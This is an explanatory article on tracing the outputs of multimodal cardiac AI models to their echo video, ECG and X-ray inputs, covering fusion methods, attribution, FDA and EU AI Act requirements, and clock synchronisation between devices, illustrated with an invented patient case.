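# Making clinical AI that combines video, waveforms and images traceable to reviewers

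## How these models work and what a trace has to show

A multimodal clinical model is a machine-learning system that takes in several kinds of data, or modalities, about one patient and returns one output, such as the probability of a disease or a draft report. In heart medicine, the usual modalities are video, waveforms and still images. The video is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the beating heart. Waveforms are signals that a device samples continuously, such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Still images include chest X-rays. The output alone doesn't show which moments and regions in the data it is based on, which makes it hard for a treating doctor or regulator to check. A trace is a record that links the output to the data and steps that produced it.

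The worked numbers from here on come from one invented patient and an invented model. The patient has a heart ultrasound, stored as a 2-second loop at 50 frames a second, or 100 frames. During the same examination, a separate device records a 12-lead ECG for 10 seconds at 500 samples a second. The patient also has one chest X-ray. From all three inputs, the model gives a probability of 0.82 that the patient's pumping function is reduced, meaning that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes out less than half of its blood with each beat (an ejection fraction below 50%). The base rate among comparable patients is 0.20, so the model has raised the odds from 0.25 to about 4.6, a factor of 18. A reviewer will want to know what in the three inputs accounts for that increase.

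### What the model receives

The model receives all of these inputs as arrays of numbers. A still image is a grid of pixels, height by width, with one brightness value per pixel if it is grey and three if it is in colour. A video is a stack of these grids, one per frame. An ECG is a table of voltages, with a row for each lead (one electrical viewing angle on the heart) and a column for each sampling instant. *ChemoCardioNet*, a model that predicts heart damage from chemotherapy, uses similar arrays, with the ultrasound arranged as frames × height × width × channels and the ECG as time steps × leads. In the constructed case, the ECG has 12 leads with 5,000 samples each, taken 2 milliseconds apart, for a total of 60,000 voltages. The ultrasound has a new frame every 20 milliseconds, so each frame spans ten ECG samples.

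The arrays that enter a model are usually much smaller than the files in the archive. EchoPrime, the ultrasound model that Vukadinovic, Chiu and colleagues present in *Comprehensive echocardiogram evaluation with view primed vision language AI*, takes 16 frames per clip, every second frame, at 224 × 224 pixels. Applied to the constructed loop, one such clip would cover about 0.6 seconds and leave out 84 of the 100 frames. If the beat that matters falls in the other 1.4 seconds, no explanation method can recover it, because the model never received it. Shibata, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *CardioCLIP*, shrink X-rays of more than 2,000 pixels a side to 224, so each pixel in the input represents a block of roughly nine by nine in the original. A trace that gives only the file names doesn't show which frames the model received or how much the images were shrunk.

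### Encoders, embeddings and fusion

An encoder is the part of the network that turns one of these arrays into an embedding, a fairly short list of numbers arranged so that similar recordings get similar lists. EchoPrime's video encoder condenses a clip of 2.4 million values into 512. Such models need a trace basically because the location of a finding stops being explicit at this first step, since none of the 512 values stands for a particular heart wall or frame.

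A voltage table and a pixel grid have little in common, so each modality typically gets its own encoder, as the review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes. Somewhere the streams have to meet, and that step is fusion. Hoang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of multimodal machine learning models for heart failure classification*, distinguish three places where it can happen:

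- Early fusion joins the raw data. In the constructed case, one network would take voltages and pixels side by side.
- Intermediate (or middle) fusion joins the embeddings, so that later layers can compute on an ECG feature and an ultrasound feature together.
- Late fusion runs a complete model for each modality and combines only their results, for example by averaging three probabilities.

Of the 15 heart-failure studies in their review, 10 used late fusion, 7 used early fusion and 5 used middle fusion, with some trying more than one. Middle fusion needs many cases before a network can learn how the modalities interact, and most of these studies were small. Late fusion treats the modalities as independent evidence, which is a weakness because an ECG abnormality and a weak heart wall often have the same cause. The choice of fusion method also determines much of what a trace can later recover.

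### Systems that exist

EchoPrime, described in a paper that *Nature* accepted in November 2025, is a large model of this family. It was trained on 12,124,168 ultrasound videos from 275,442 examinations of 108,913 patients at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, each paired with the cardiologist's report on the same examination. One encoder embeds the video and another embeds the report. Training moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

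In use, EchoPrime first classifies each video into one of 58 standard views (camera angles on the heart). An attention module then gives every video a weight for each part of the heart, so that the apical views count heavily for the left ventricle and the view from above the breastbone counts for the aorta. The system uses the weighted average of the video embeddings to retrieve the 50 past reports that fit it best. It returns the average ejection fraction from those reports, and it adds a finding such as fluid around the heart to the draft if more than half of them contain it.

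Vukadinovic and colleagues measured EchoPrime's performance mostly by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with a condition above a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is no better than guessing). The mean AUC was 0.92 on held-out Cedars-Sinai patients and 0.85 to 0.89 at four other health systems. Estimates of ejection fraction were off by 4.79 percentage points on average at Cedars-Sinai and by 4.14 to 6.46 elsewhere. These are good figures, but they all come from stored examinations rather than prospective use. EchoPrime also does not use ECGs or X-rays, and its developers excluded the still images from ultrasound examinations.

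CardioCLIP combines an ECG with a chest X-ray. Shibata and colleagues trained it on 24,135 same-day pairs from 9,458 patients at Kobe University Hospital, using ultrasound only to provide the correct answers. For an ejection fraction below 50%, the same target as in the constructed case, the AUC was 0.87. Adding the X-ray to the ECG improved the AUC by between 0.02 and 0.09. For a second target, an ultrasound ratio that reflects filling pressure in the heart, the study detected no gain from adding the X-ray. An input can therefore matter for one output but not another, so a trace has to show what each input contributed to each output.

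The preprint *Reading the Whole Heart* (Agostini, Böhi and colleagues, 2026) describes LAMAE, a network that combines video, waveforms and images. It was trained on hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified patient records. During training, about 95% of the input was hidden, including whole ECG leads and whole video frames, and the network had to reconstruct the missing parts from whatever remained in any modality. LAMAE uses intermediate fusion, with one shared attention layer exchanging information between the embeddings of all leads, frames and images. It predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.916, slightly higher than the 0.905 of an otherwise similar model without the exchange and the 0.902 of ProbMED, an earlier model that learned from the same three kinds of data plus text.

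Few hospital stays include all three kinds of data. The 658,847 stays in the dataset held 800,035 ECGs and 227,835 X-ray studies but only 7,243 ultrasound examinations, so at most about 1.1% of the stays can contain all three. When Agostini and colleagues tested how well the model estimated ejection fraction, they gave it ultrasound alone. In *A Language-Signal-Vision Multimodal Framework for Multitask Cardiac Analysis*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found only 1,524 patients in the same database with laboratory tests, an ECG and an ultrasound from a single admission.

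Reviews also found few studies that combined modalities. Hoang and colleagues, whose search ended in November 2024, found no heart-failure study that combined three or more, even counting tables of clinical data as a modality. *Unimodal to multimodal*, a review of models for heart-valve disease, counted 16 multimodal studies and 179 that used a single modality. The model in the constructed case therefore goes a step beyond what these papers tested and does not represent a product already in use on the wards.

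### Why a sentence is easier to trace than a heartbeat

Suppose a model summarises a referral letter and states that the patient fainted twice. It can quote the sentence that says so. A reviewer can understand the quote immediately and search the letter to check whether it appears there.

An ECG contains no sentences. Somebody has to decide what the smallest citable piece is, the evidence unit. A single sample of 2 milliseconds means nothing by itself. A heartbeat does, but software must first work out where each beat starts and stops. Ultrasound is harder still, because poor movement of a heart wall does not appear in any one frame. It is a difference between frames, and the wall shifts position from one to the next. Tying a statement to such a location is grounding, and for the constructed case it would take the following:

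| Recording | Size | Evidence unit | What a pointer must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound loop | 100 frames, 20 ms apart | A heart wall during part of a beat | First and last frame, and an outline that follows the wall |
| ECG | 12 leads × 5,000 samples, 2 ms apart | A beat, or one wave within it | Lead, first and last sample |
| Chest X-ray | One pixel grid | A region, such as the heart's outline | A box in the coordinates of the original image |

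How finely a model divides its input also limits how precise a trace can be. LAMAE cuts each ECG lead into blocks of 50 samples, a tenth of a second, and each X-ray into 196 squares. An attribution to one ECG block cannot by itself separate two events within that block.

Text output is not necessarily easy to trace. When EchoPrime drafts a finding, the wording comes from reports on earlier examinations. A reviewer could locate the finding in those reports, but it would describe another patient's heart, while the evidence about this patient is in the videos.

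### Provenance, attribution and audit

People often ask for an "explainable" model when they want one of three quite different records.

Provenance covers which loop, ECG and X-ray the model received, which devices they came from, and how they were processed beforehand. For the constructed case, that includes the list of frames the model received. For a system like EchoPrime, it should also include the 50 retrieved reports, since the output is an average over them. Even complete provenance doesn't show whether the ECG affected the output.

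Attribution scores parts of the input by how much they mattered. In the constructed case, those scores have to account for the difference between 0.20 and 0.82. The number of inputs from each recording is not a substitute for these scores. For a patient with one recording of each kind, LAMAE's final summary averages 21 vectors, with 12 from ECG leads, 8 from video frames and 1 from the X-ray. The X-ray doesn't necessarily have 1/21 of the influence, especially because the shared layer has already mixed information from every recording into every vector. Nawaz, Edinat and colleagues (2026), in *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, stress that modalities are interdependent, and that the probability of a diagnosis given all of them is not simply the product of the probabilities given each. This creates a deeper difficulty for attribution, because when two recordings matter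 only in combination, any division of the credit between them is partly a convention.

For an audit, the trace must record when the model ran, which version was used, what the screen showed and to whom, and enough detail for a second run to return 0.82. In the set-up Agostini and colleagues describe, the software picks one ECG and one video at random from the hospital stay, then takes 8 frames from a randomly placed window. Unless the log records these random choices, a rerun may use different frames and give a different probability, and an investigator could not tell whether the model had changed.

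### Faithful or merely plausible

A trace is faithful to the degree that it shows what the model used, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a clinician. The two are easy to confuse because plausibility is much easier to check. A cardiologist can judge it by looking at the trace.

Vukadinovic and colleagues asked three cardiologists to rate how important each view is for each part of the heart. They found that EchoPrime's attention weights put similar emphasis on the important views, and described the model as "inherently clinically interpretable". This agreement is evidence that the weights are plausible. The weights are also used to calculate the output, so they show part of how the model produces it at the level of whole videos. Neither the weights nor their similarity to the cardiologists' ratings shows which heartbeat or heart wall mattered within a video.

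*EchoAlign* (2026) notes that EchoPrime and its predecessor EchoCLIP pair each video with the report on the entire examination, so training ties a video to findings that it does not show. As a result, a model of this type can associate a finding with scanner settings or patient demographics instead of anything visible in the heart. In the constructed case, the 0.82 could have come mainly from the settings of a scanner that staff use for the sickest patients, while the trace highlighted a sluggish heart wall. The cardiologist would then agree with a false trace. Conversely, a trace that marks an empty corner of the X-ray looks absurd, but if it is faithful, it reveals a serious fault in the model.

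Zhang and colleagues' analysis of their own model emphasized the T-wave, the part of the ECG in which the heart muscle recharges, for patients at high risk of heart failure. They concede that, without a fuller account of the decision process, it is unclear whether the T-wave was decisive or whether the emphasis fitted established clinical knowledge. They add that most explanation methods cover one modality at a time, even inside multimodal models, and so miss how the modalities act together. Somebody has to delete the cited beats from the input, or keep nothing else, and see whether the 0.82 changes, because a more convincing picture would not settle whether those beats mattered.

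## Deciding what each reviewer must be able to check

A trace could record everything, down to each voltage and each intermediate value inside the network. An investigator would need much of that record, but nobody on a ward round could use it. Before building anything, a developer has to decide who will check the output, how long they will have and what they will need to find out, and the law settles only part of this.

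### Four reviewers

The treating clinician has the least time. In the constructed case, a doctor sees the 0.82 between two patients and must decide whether to order more tests or start treatment. She can play the 2-second ultrasound loop several times in a minute, but she can't search 60,000 ECG voltages for the beat that mattered, so the trace has to open the recordings at the right place. It also has to show whether a recording was missing or too poor to use.

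A second reader, such as the cardiologist who signs the final report, has several minutes and forms a separate opinion from the recordings. That reader needs to see both the parts of the recordings that the trace cites and the parts it omits, including any frames the model never received, because a model can miss a finding as easily as misread one.

An incident investigator starts work after something has gone wrong, for example when a later scan shows that the patient's heart pumps normally. The fault could lie in the recordings, the model, the screen or the doctor's decision, and the investigator needs to rerun the model to tell which.

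Before approval, a regulator wants to know whether the output and the trace are reliable across many patients, because it rarely makes decisions about a single patient. After approval, it wants to know whether they stay reliable as scanners, patients and software versions change.

| Reviewer | Time | Questions in the constructed case | Record that answers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician | Seconds to minutes | Does the 0.82 belong to this patient and this examination? Where should I look? Was any input missing or unusable? | Patient and examination identifiers; links that open the loop, ECG and X-ray at the cited frames, beat and region; input warnings |
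| Second reader | Minutes | Do the full recordings support reduced pumping function? Did the model receive the beats that I find important? How much did the ECG and X-ray add? | Original recordings, marked to show what the model received; the contribution of each modality |
| Incident investigator | Days | Does a rerun return 0.82? What did the doctor see, and when? Has anything changed since? | Exact inputs and random choices; model and software versions; a timed record of the display and the doctor's response |
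| Regulator | Before and after approval | Of the patients who score about 0.82, do about 82% have reduced function? Does the cited evidence account for the output across patients? Did an update change either answer? | Test results by patient group and scanner; tests of the trace itself; version history and incident reports |

When the model runs, the system should save what the investigator needs, because the full record can't be rebuilt later from the clinician's short view. Software can produce the short view from that record, and the screen should show only as much as the clinician needs.

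### When decision support is a device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software generally counts as one if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of that definition. FDA sets out how it reads the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to FDA slides on the subject, the agency published this final guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, after an earlier final version in 2022. The guidance doesn't bind anyone, but the statute behind it does. A software function escapes the device definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

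1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on a sample such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
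4. It enables that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The constructed model fails the first criterion on every input, because FDA counts X-rays and ultrasound as medical images and an ECG waveform as a pattern. Even software that only detects heart rate from the waveform fails. The model is therefore a device, and a good trace can't keep a product of this kind outside FDA's oversight. Independent review is one of four conditions, and meeting it doesn't make up for failing another.

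The 2026 revision loosened the test, but not in ways that help AI that combines video, waveforms and images. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) cites FDA's statement that separate measurements, such as routine vital signs taken at clinic visits, generally do not form a pattern by themselves. FDA also intends not to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of FDA's examples is software that estimates the risk of death and complications after a lung transplant from the patient's clinical characteristics and published evidence. FDA would still oversee the same function if it also used medical images.

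A developer can, however, place the device boundary between two pieces of software. FDA treats a finished radiology report, or an ECG report with a professional's annotations, as medical information. A program that reads only the cardiologist's written ejection fraction and lists treatment options could fall outside the device definition if it met the other criteria. The model that estimated the ejection fraction from the loop would still be a device. This split makes tracing harder, because the treatment program can quote the report but a reviewer who wants to see the frames behind it has to go back to the other product. The two products therefore need a shared reference to the examination.

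Although the fourth criterion can't exempt the constructed model, FDA's advice on meeting it is a useful description of what independent review takes. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give:

- the intended use, users and patients;
- the required inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be;
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
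- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

Only the last item on this list differs from one patient to the next. In the constructed case, the doctor might learn from it that one ECG lead had come loose. A developer could supply everything on the list without identifying any particular heartbeat, so a trace to specific video frames and heartbeats goes beyond the advice.

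FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of a recommendation. The National Law Review reports that the revision removed most of the language about such decisions from the third criterion, and that FDA will now also weigh the level of automation under the fourth. Lack of time matters for the doctor in the first row of the table too, because the link to the right heartbeat does not protect her if she has no time to open it.

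### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The constructed model returns a probability and is not generative. It would become generative if it also drafted a report, and FDA is already dealing with products that do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Both received FDA's Breakthrough designation in 2026, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit sale.

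On 18 August 2026, FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper open for public comment. It is neither draft nor final guidance. FDA states that the paper proposes no policy changes or evidence requirements and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to adopt its ideas. Rick Abramson, who directs FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said that the goal is formal guidance. That may take a while. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance documents came only years later.

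FDA's proposed risk scheme has two axes. The first is what a function does, from giving non-directive information, to directing the user to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, lists some of FDA's examples. A cardiovascular risk score counts as non-directive. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high in the scheme even though it is only information.

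By itself, the 0.82 resembles the risk score. A message telling the doctor to start heart-failure drugs today would move the same model along the activity axis, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not move it back in FDA's view. The evidence would also have to support the treatment, since a weak heart wall can justify a probability without justifying a particular drug.

For the period before approval, FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach, which borrows from the way doctors train and obtain licences. It has two stages:

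- Benchmarking tests the device outside clinical care on up to ten elements. These include calibration, the handling of measurements, performance in patient subgroups and whether repeated runs agree.
- Clinical confirmation tests it under real or realistic conditions. The options range from stored patient data and shadow deployment, in which the device runs but its output stays hidden from care, to actors playing patients, clinicians judging real cases and prospective studies.

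According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, FDA would evaluate the final product as users encounter it, not just the underlying model. Presumably that includes any evidence shown on the screen. But none of the ten elements Innolitics lists tests whether the cited evidence produced the output. A device could do well on all ten while pointing to the wrong beat, so developers would have to add that test themselves.

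Much of the discussion of transparency is about foundation models, the general-purpose models that many device makers get from another company. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that limited insight into how these models work and what went into their training makes it hard to attribute an error to the device itself. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that device makers may also be unable to see updates to the models. FDA suggests a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would confidentially give FDA information that device makers could cite. Innolitics reports that the suggested contents include the origin of training data, known failures in healthcare, commitments to announce updates and the availability of audit logs. The update notices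 and audit logs would be the most useful to an investigator, since a rerun proves very little if the model has been updated without notice.

FDA is considering three kinds of post-approval monitoring: repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for a decline in performance. In return, it might accept more uncertainty before approval. The clinician review would require stored inputs. In the constructed case, a clinician with only the 0.82 and the drafted text could not tell whether the report is correct, only whether it reads well.

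### Disagreements in the comments

Commenters filed more than 500 responses, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports using the risk scheme's two axes to plan risk controls and evidence, but objects to using them as a new classification system. It wants objective criteria and worked examples, because otherwise two manufacturers could place similar products differently. It also rejects the assumption that software for patients is riskier than software for professionals. Covington adds that FDA's paper doesn't show how the grid maps onto the agency's three existing device classes or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

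The Chamber argues that the word "competency" suggests a human-like general ability, and asks FDA to test specific tasks instead. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. Her more basic objection is that the paper does not explain how to set design requirements for a product with variable outputs, even though acceptance criteria should come from those requirements. Traces need testable requirements too. "The highlighted beat must be relevant" would become testable if it were restated as "removing the highlighted beat must lower the probability by at least a stated amount."

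Innolitics strongly supports shifting evidence collection from before approval to after. It argues that a premarket study covers one version of a device in one population, months before launch, while monitoring catches failures that no study could predict. The company has a commercial interest in cheaper approvals, but it is right about the limits of premarket studies. However, doctors would meanwhile be using a device whose faults nobody had found yet. Lenz doubts that FDA will make the change, because existing guidance already allows a similar trade and, in her experience, the agency has been reluctant to make it.

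The sharpest dispute is over who is responsible for mistakes. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because, they argue, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA is still asking how to divide monitoring duties among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. A maker would still have to show that its device is safe and effective even if it cited a master file, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

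The Chamber wants the risk rating to reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. If FDA agreed, the manufacturer would have to prove less when a doctor reviews the output, and the doctor would have to do more of the checking. That is fair only if the doctor can check the output, which depends on the trace and on whether clinicians who have one catch more errors.

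### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) deals with records and human oversight more directly. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I and needs an independent conformity assessment. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws. It generally puts diagnostic software in class IIa or higher, which requires such an assessment, so the constructed model would be high-risk. Four sets of duties bear on its trace:

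- Logging (Article 12): the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates.
- Retention (Articles 19 and 26): the provider, here the developer, and the deployer, here the hospital, must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Transparency (Article 13): deployers must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover, where relevant, how to interpret the output and how to collect, store and read the logs.
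- Human oversight (Article 14): the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on it, and disregard, override or stop it.

These duties let the developer decide much of what a trace contains. Article 12 prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, and not for medical devices. A log that recorded the time, the user and the 0.82 might satisfy a narrow reading of the article and still not allow a rerun. Six months is also short for a chronic disease. If the error in the constructed case were discovered at a yearly check-up, both parties could already have deleted their logs, unless another law required them to keep the data longer.

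Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on AI systems with the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. It does not cover a medical device that is high-risk only because of Annex I. The patient in the constructed case would therefore have no right under this article to learn what role the model played, even though the hospital must have staff who can interpret the model's output.

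None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the start to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, including medical devices. For the uses in Annex III, the duties start on 2 December 2027. A model on the market before its start date must meet the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

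A pending revision of the device rules could matter more than the postponement. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Articles 12 to 14 do not apply directly to products in Section B, so their requirements would apply to device makers only through later acts under the device rules. Unless the EU adopts that change, developers should plan for 2 August 2028. Designing for the four duties now carries little risk, because hospitals and investigators will need the same records whichever law requires them.

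### A requirements list

For a developer of a model like the constructed one, the legal duties are these:

- In the United States, meet FDA's device requirements, including premarket review where they call for it. Analysing an ultrasound, an X-ray or an ECG waveform is enough to bring software with a medical purpose under them.
- In the EU, from 2 August 2028 under current law, build in automatic event logging and keep the logs under the developer's control for at least six months. Hospitals have the same duty for theirs.
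- From the same date, give hospitals instructions that enable staff to interpret the output and the logs, and design the system so that staff can override or stop it.

The following points are good practice, and none of the provisions above spells them out as a duty:

- Link each finding to its frames, ECG lead and samples, or image region, and let the second reader see what the model did not receive.
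- Warn the clinician on the first screen about missing or poor inputs, as FDA recommends for decision support outside the device definition.
- Save the exact inputs, random choices, versions and display, so that an investigator's rerun returns the same number.
- Keep that record for as long as the hospital keeps the recordings themselves.
- Set a pass mark for the trace before testing it, and repeat the test after every update, including updates to a model from another company.

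## Recording the inputs on a common clock

A trace can link a finding to both its video frames and the heartbeat recorded at the same time only if the devices' clocks match. In the constructed case, the ultrasound machine and the ECG recorder have separate clocks. Suppose the 2-second ultrasound loop starts 4 seconds into the 10-second ECG, and the trace cites a frame in which a heart wall looks sluggish. The software compares the timestamps in the two files to show the reviewer the ECG at that moment. If one clock is wrong, the link opens the ECG at the wrong place.

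The patient's heart beats 75 times a minute, so one cycle lasts 0.8 seconds. If the ultrasound clock is 0.4 seconds behind the ECG clock, the software pairs every frame with an ECG sample from half a cycle earlier. The left ventricle is fullest around the R-wave, the tall spike at the start of each contraction, and emptiest around the end of the T-wave, 0.3 to 0.4 seconds later. A frame of a full ventricle would appear beside the end of a T-wave, as if the ventricle had failed to empty. An offset of a whole cycle would be harder to notice, because every frame would be paired with the same point in an adjacent beat.

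A clock error does not always change the output. With late fusion, the ECG and the ultrasound go through separate models, so the output of 0.82 would be the same however far apart the clocks were, and no test of the model's accuracy would reveal the error. But if the software uses the ECG to choose which frames to measure, a clock error can make the output wrong.

### How far out hospital clocks are

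*Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* (Goodwin, Eytan and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Julian Goldman that checked more than 1,700 clocks and 1,300 medical devices at four hospitals and found inaccurate timekeeping throughout. RAPS's *Will EMRs Drive Adoption of New Software Synchronization Abilities?* (2012) reports that only 3% of the devices in the study showed the correct time, 20% were off by half an hour or more, and the average error was more than 24 minutes. One ultrasound machine was over 42 years behind. The average must exclude it, because that machine alone would have added about nine days.

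The study is old, but the cause remains. According to *Device Clock Synchronization*, a page from MD PnP, the device-interoperability programme that Goldman directs, most medical devices do not get the time from a network. Staff typically set the clocks by hand twice a year or when a device is serviced. Ten years after the RAPS article, Goodwin and colleagues wrote that many devices still lacked network synchronisation.

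Clocks drift, so setting them correctly once is not enough. Goodwin and colleagues describe a case in which a video camera and a hospital records server drifted apart by about half a second an hour. At that rate, two clocks that agreed at the start of a clinic would be 0.4 seconds apart within 50 minutes.

### A shared clock

DICOM (2024), the standard for storing and exchanging medical images, video and waveforms, requires either a shared clock or a shared trigger when several devices record one examination together.

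DICOM (2022) suggests keeping the clocks of cardiology equipment within about 10 milliseconds of each other, a few percent of a heartbeat, with no jumps of more than a few milliseconds during a recording. For ordinary medical equipment, which mostly needs the time for record-keeping and scheduling, it suggests about 500 milliseconds. A hospital could therefore keep its ordinary clocks within tolerance and still produce the 0.4-second error. The network rarely prevents closer synchronization. According to DICOM, the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to correct their clocks from a server, keeps machines on the same local network synchronized to within about 100 microseconds.

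A device declares how it keeps time in a block of fields called the Synchronization Module. DICOM defines these among them:

- The Synchronization Frame of Reference UID is a unique identifier for one timing environment, meaning a set of equipment that shares a clock or trigger. If the ultrasound and ECG files carry the same UID, software can relate their times to each other.
- Acquisition Time Synchronized is a yes or no on whether the recording's timestamp accurately follows an external time reference.
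- Synchronization Trigger gives the device's part in any shared pulse: it sends the pulse, receives it, passes it on or does without one.
- Optional fields hold the time source, the protocol and the address of the time server.

Equipment that follows Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international standard, may use a fixed UID, 1.2.840.10008.15.1.1. A hospital that uses this UID doesn't have to create and distribute its own, but devices anywhere in the world can carry the same one. Readers can therefore learn little from it about how closely two clocks agree, and have to judge that from the protocol and the server address. Timekeepers also occasionally insert a leap second into UTC, and if this happens during a recording, the jump breaks the requirement for a steady clock.

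The UID identifies equipment, not a patient, so two patients' files can share one. The trace therefore has to match patient and examination identifiers as well. The equipment needs a new UID after a recalibration so that software doesn't treat times from before and after the change as comparable.

DICOM doesn't specify how the UID reaches each device, how the clocks get their time or how precise a timestamp must be, beyond a note that the precision should suit the clinical application. A file can therefore be marked as synchronised even if its timestamps are too inaccurate to match frames to heartbeats. Innolitics's online guide to the standard also lists the module as optional in a general ECG file. A hospital that wants its inputs to be traceable has to ask for the module when it buys equipment, measure the offset between devices, and save that measurement with its date.

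### A shared pulse

The other remedy does not require correct clocks. In a catheter laboratory, doctors film blood vessels by X-ray while a separate recorder measures blood pressure through a catheter. Electrical "X-ray on" pulses trigger the frames of the film, and DICOM describes how the pressure recorder can store the same pulses as an extra channel beside the pressure waveform. Software then matches the pulses to the frames they triggered, even if one device shows 9:00 and the other 9:24. The waveform file identifies the channel that holds the pulses, and the image file can record the delay between a pulse and the first frame.

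A marker's accuracy depends on the equipment that records it. *The PiNe box* describes a device that marks the same event on two recorders at an infant's bedside, and reports a median difference of 115 milliseconds between the two marks over 51 sessions. That is nearly six frames of the constructed loop. In one session the difference was about 3 seconds. Within a session, however, the difference varied by only 20 milliseconds on average, so software could use a mark at the start to measure most of the delay and subtract it.

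The heartbeat can also serve as a time reference, because ultrasound machines can record an ECG during the scan and software can match its R-waves to those in the 12-lead ECG. Albrecht, Lawin and colleagues tested this in *Time Bias Awareness in ECG-Based Multiple Source Data Matching*, using one healthy volunteer, a clinical ultrasound machine and a second ECG recorder. The intervals between beats differed by 2.8 milliseconds on average between the two recordings. Comparing intervals can't reveal a constant delay, because such a delay shifts every beat equally. They add that manufacturers rarely publish the delay between the ECG and the image inside an ultrasound machine. Even if that delay were known, video at 50 frames a second could place an event only to within about 10 milliseconds.

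Beat matching has a further weakness in the constructed case, where the 2-second loop contains only two or three R-waves. In a steady rhythm, these fit several places in the 10-second ECG equally well. A rough clock time solves this if the clocks agree to within less than 0.4 seconds, because only one of the candidate beats then fits. The R-waves can then provide the fine alignment.

### Recordings made at different times

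A common clock can't align recordings that don't overlap in time. If the patient's only ECG is from last week, none of its heartbeats matches a frame of today's ultrasound, and a trace that linked them would be false. The trace should include each recording's acquisition time, the source of that time, and the interval between recordings, such as "ECG 7 days and 3 hours before ultrasound". The interval should appear both on the screen and in the stored report. The same applies to the chest X-ray, which captures one instant at an unknown point in the heartbeat and was probably taken in another room.

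The interval also affects how much weight a reviewer should give the older recording. A heart attack or a new drug can change the heart within a week. The interval is often hard to see in multimodal datasets, because the software combines whatever recordings the hospital has. LAMAE, for example, draws an ECG and a video at random from one hospital stay, so the two could be days apart.

A clock error of 24 minutes is trivial over a week, but within one examination it could hide a real overlap between recordings or create a false one. Software should therefore call two recordings simultaneous only if they share a timing environment with a known offset or a common pulse, not simply because their timestamps are close.

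### From the model's input back to the source

Even with perfect clocks, a reviewer can't use a pointer to "frame 10 of the model's input" to find the corresponding image in the original loop. The trace also needs a processing map, which lists every step between the archived file and the array that entered the model, along with each step's settings. Software can then work backwards from the model's input to the archived file.

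The constructed model takes 32 frames from the loop, every third frame starting with frame 1. Its *k*th frame is source frame 1 + 3(*k* − 1), so its 10th is source frame 28. DICOM (2026) gives the time of source frame *n* as:

time = Frame Delay + Frame Time × (*n* − 1)

Frame Time is the nominal gap between frames, here 20 milliseconds, and Frame Delay is the wait before the first frame, here zero. Frame 28 therefore falls at 27 × 20 = 540 milliseconds. The last frame the model receives is number 94. The map shows a second reader which 68 frames the model did not receive.

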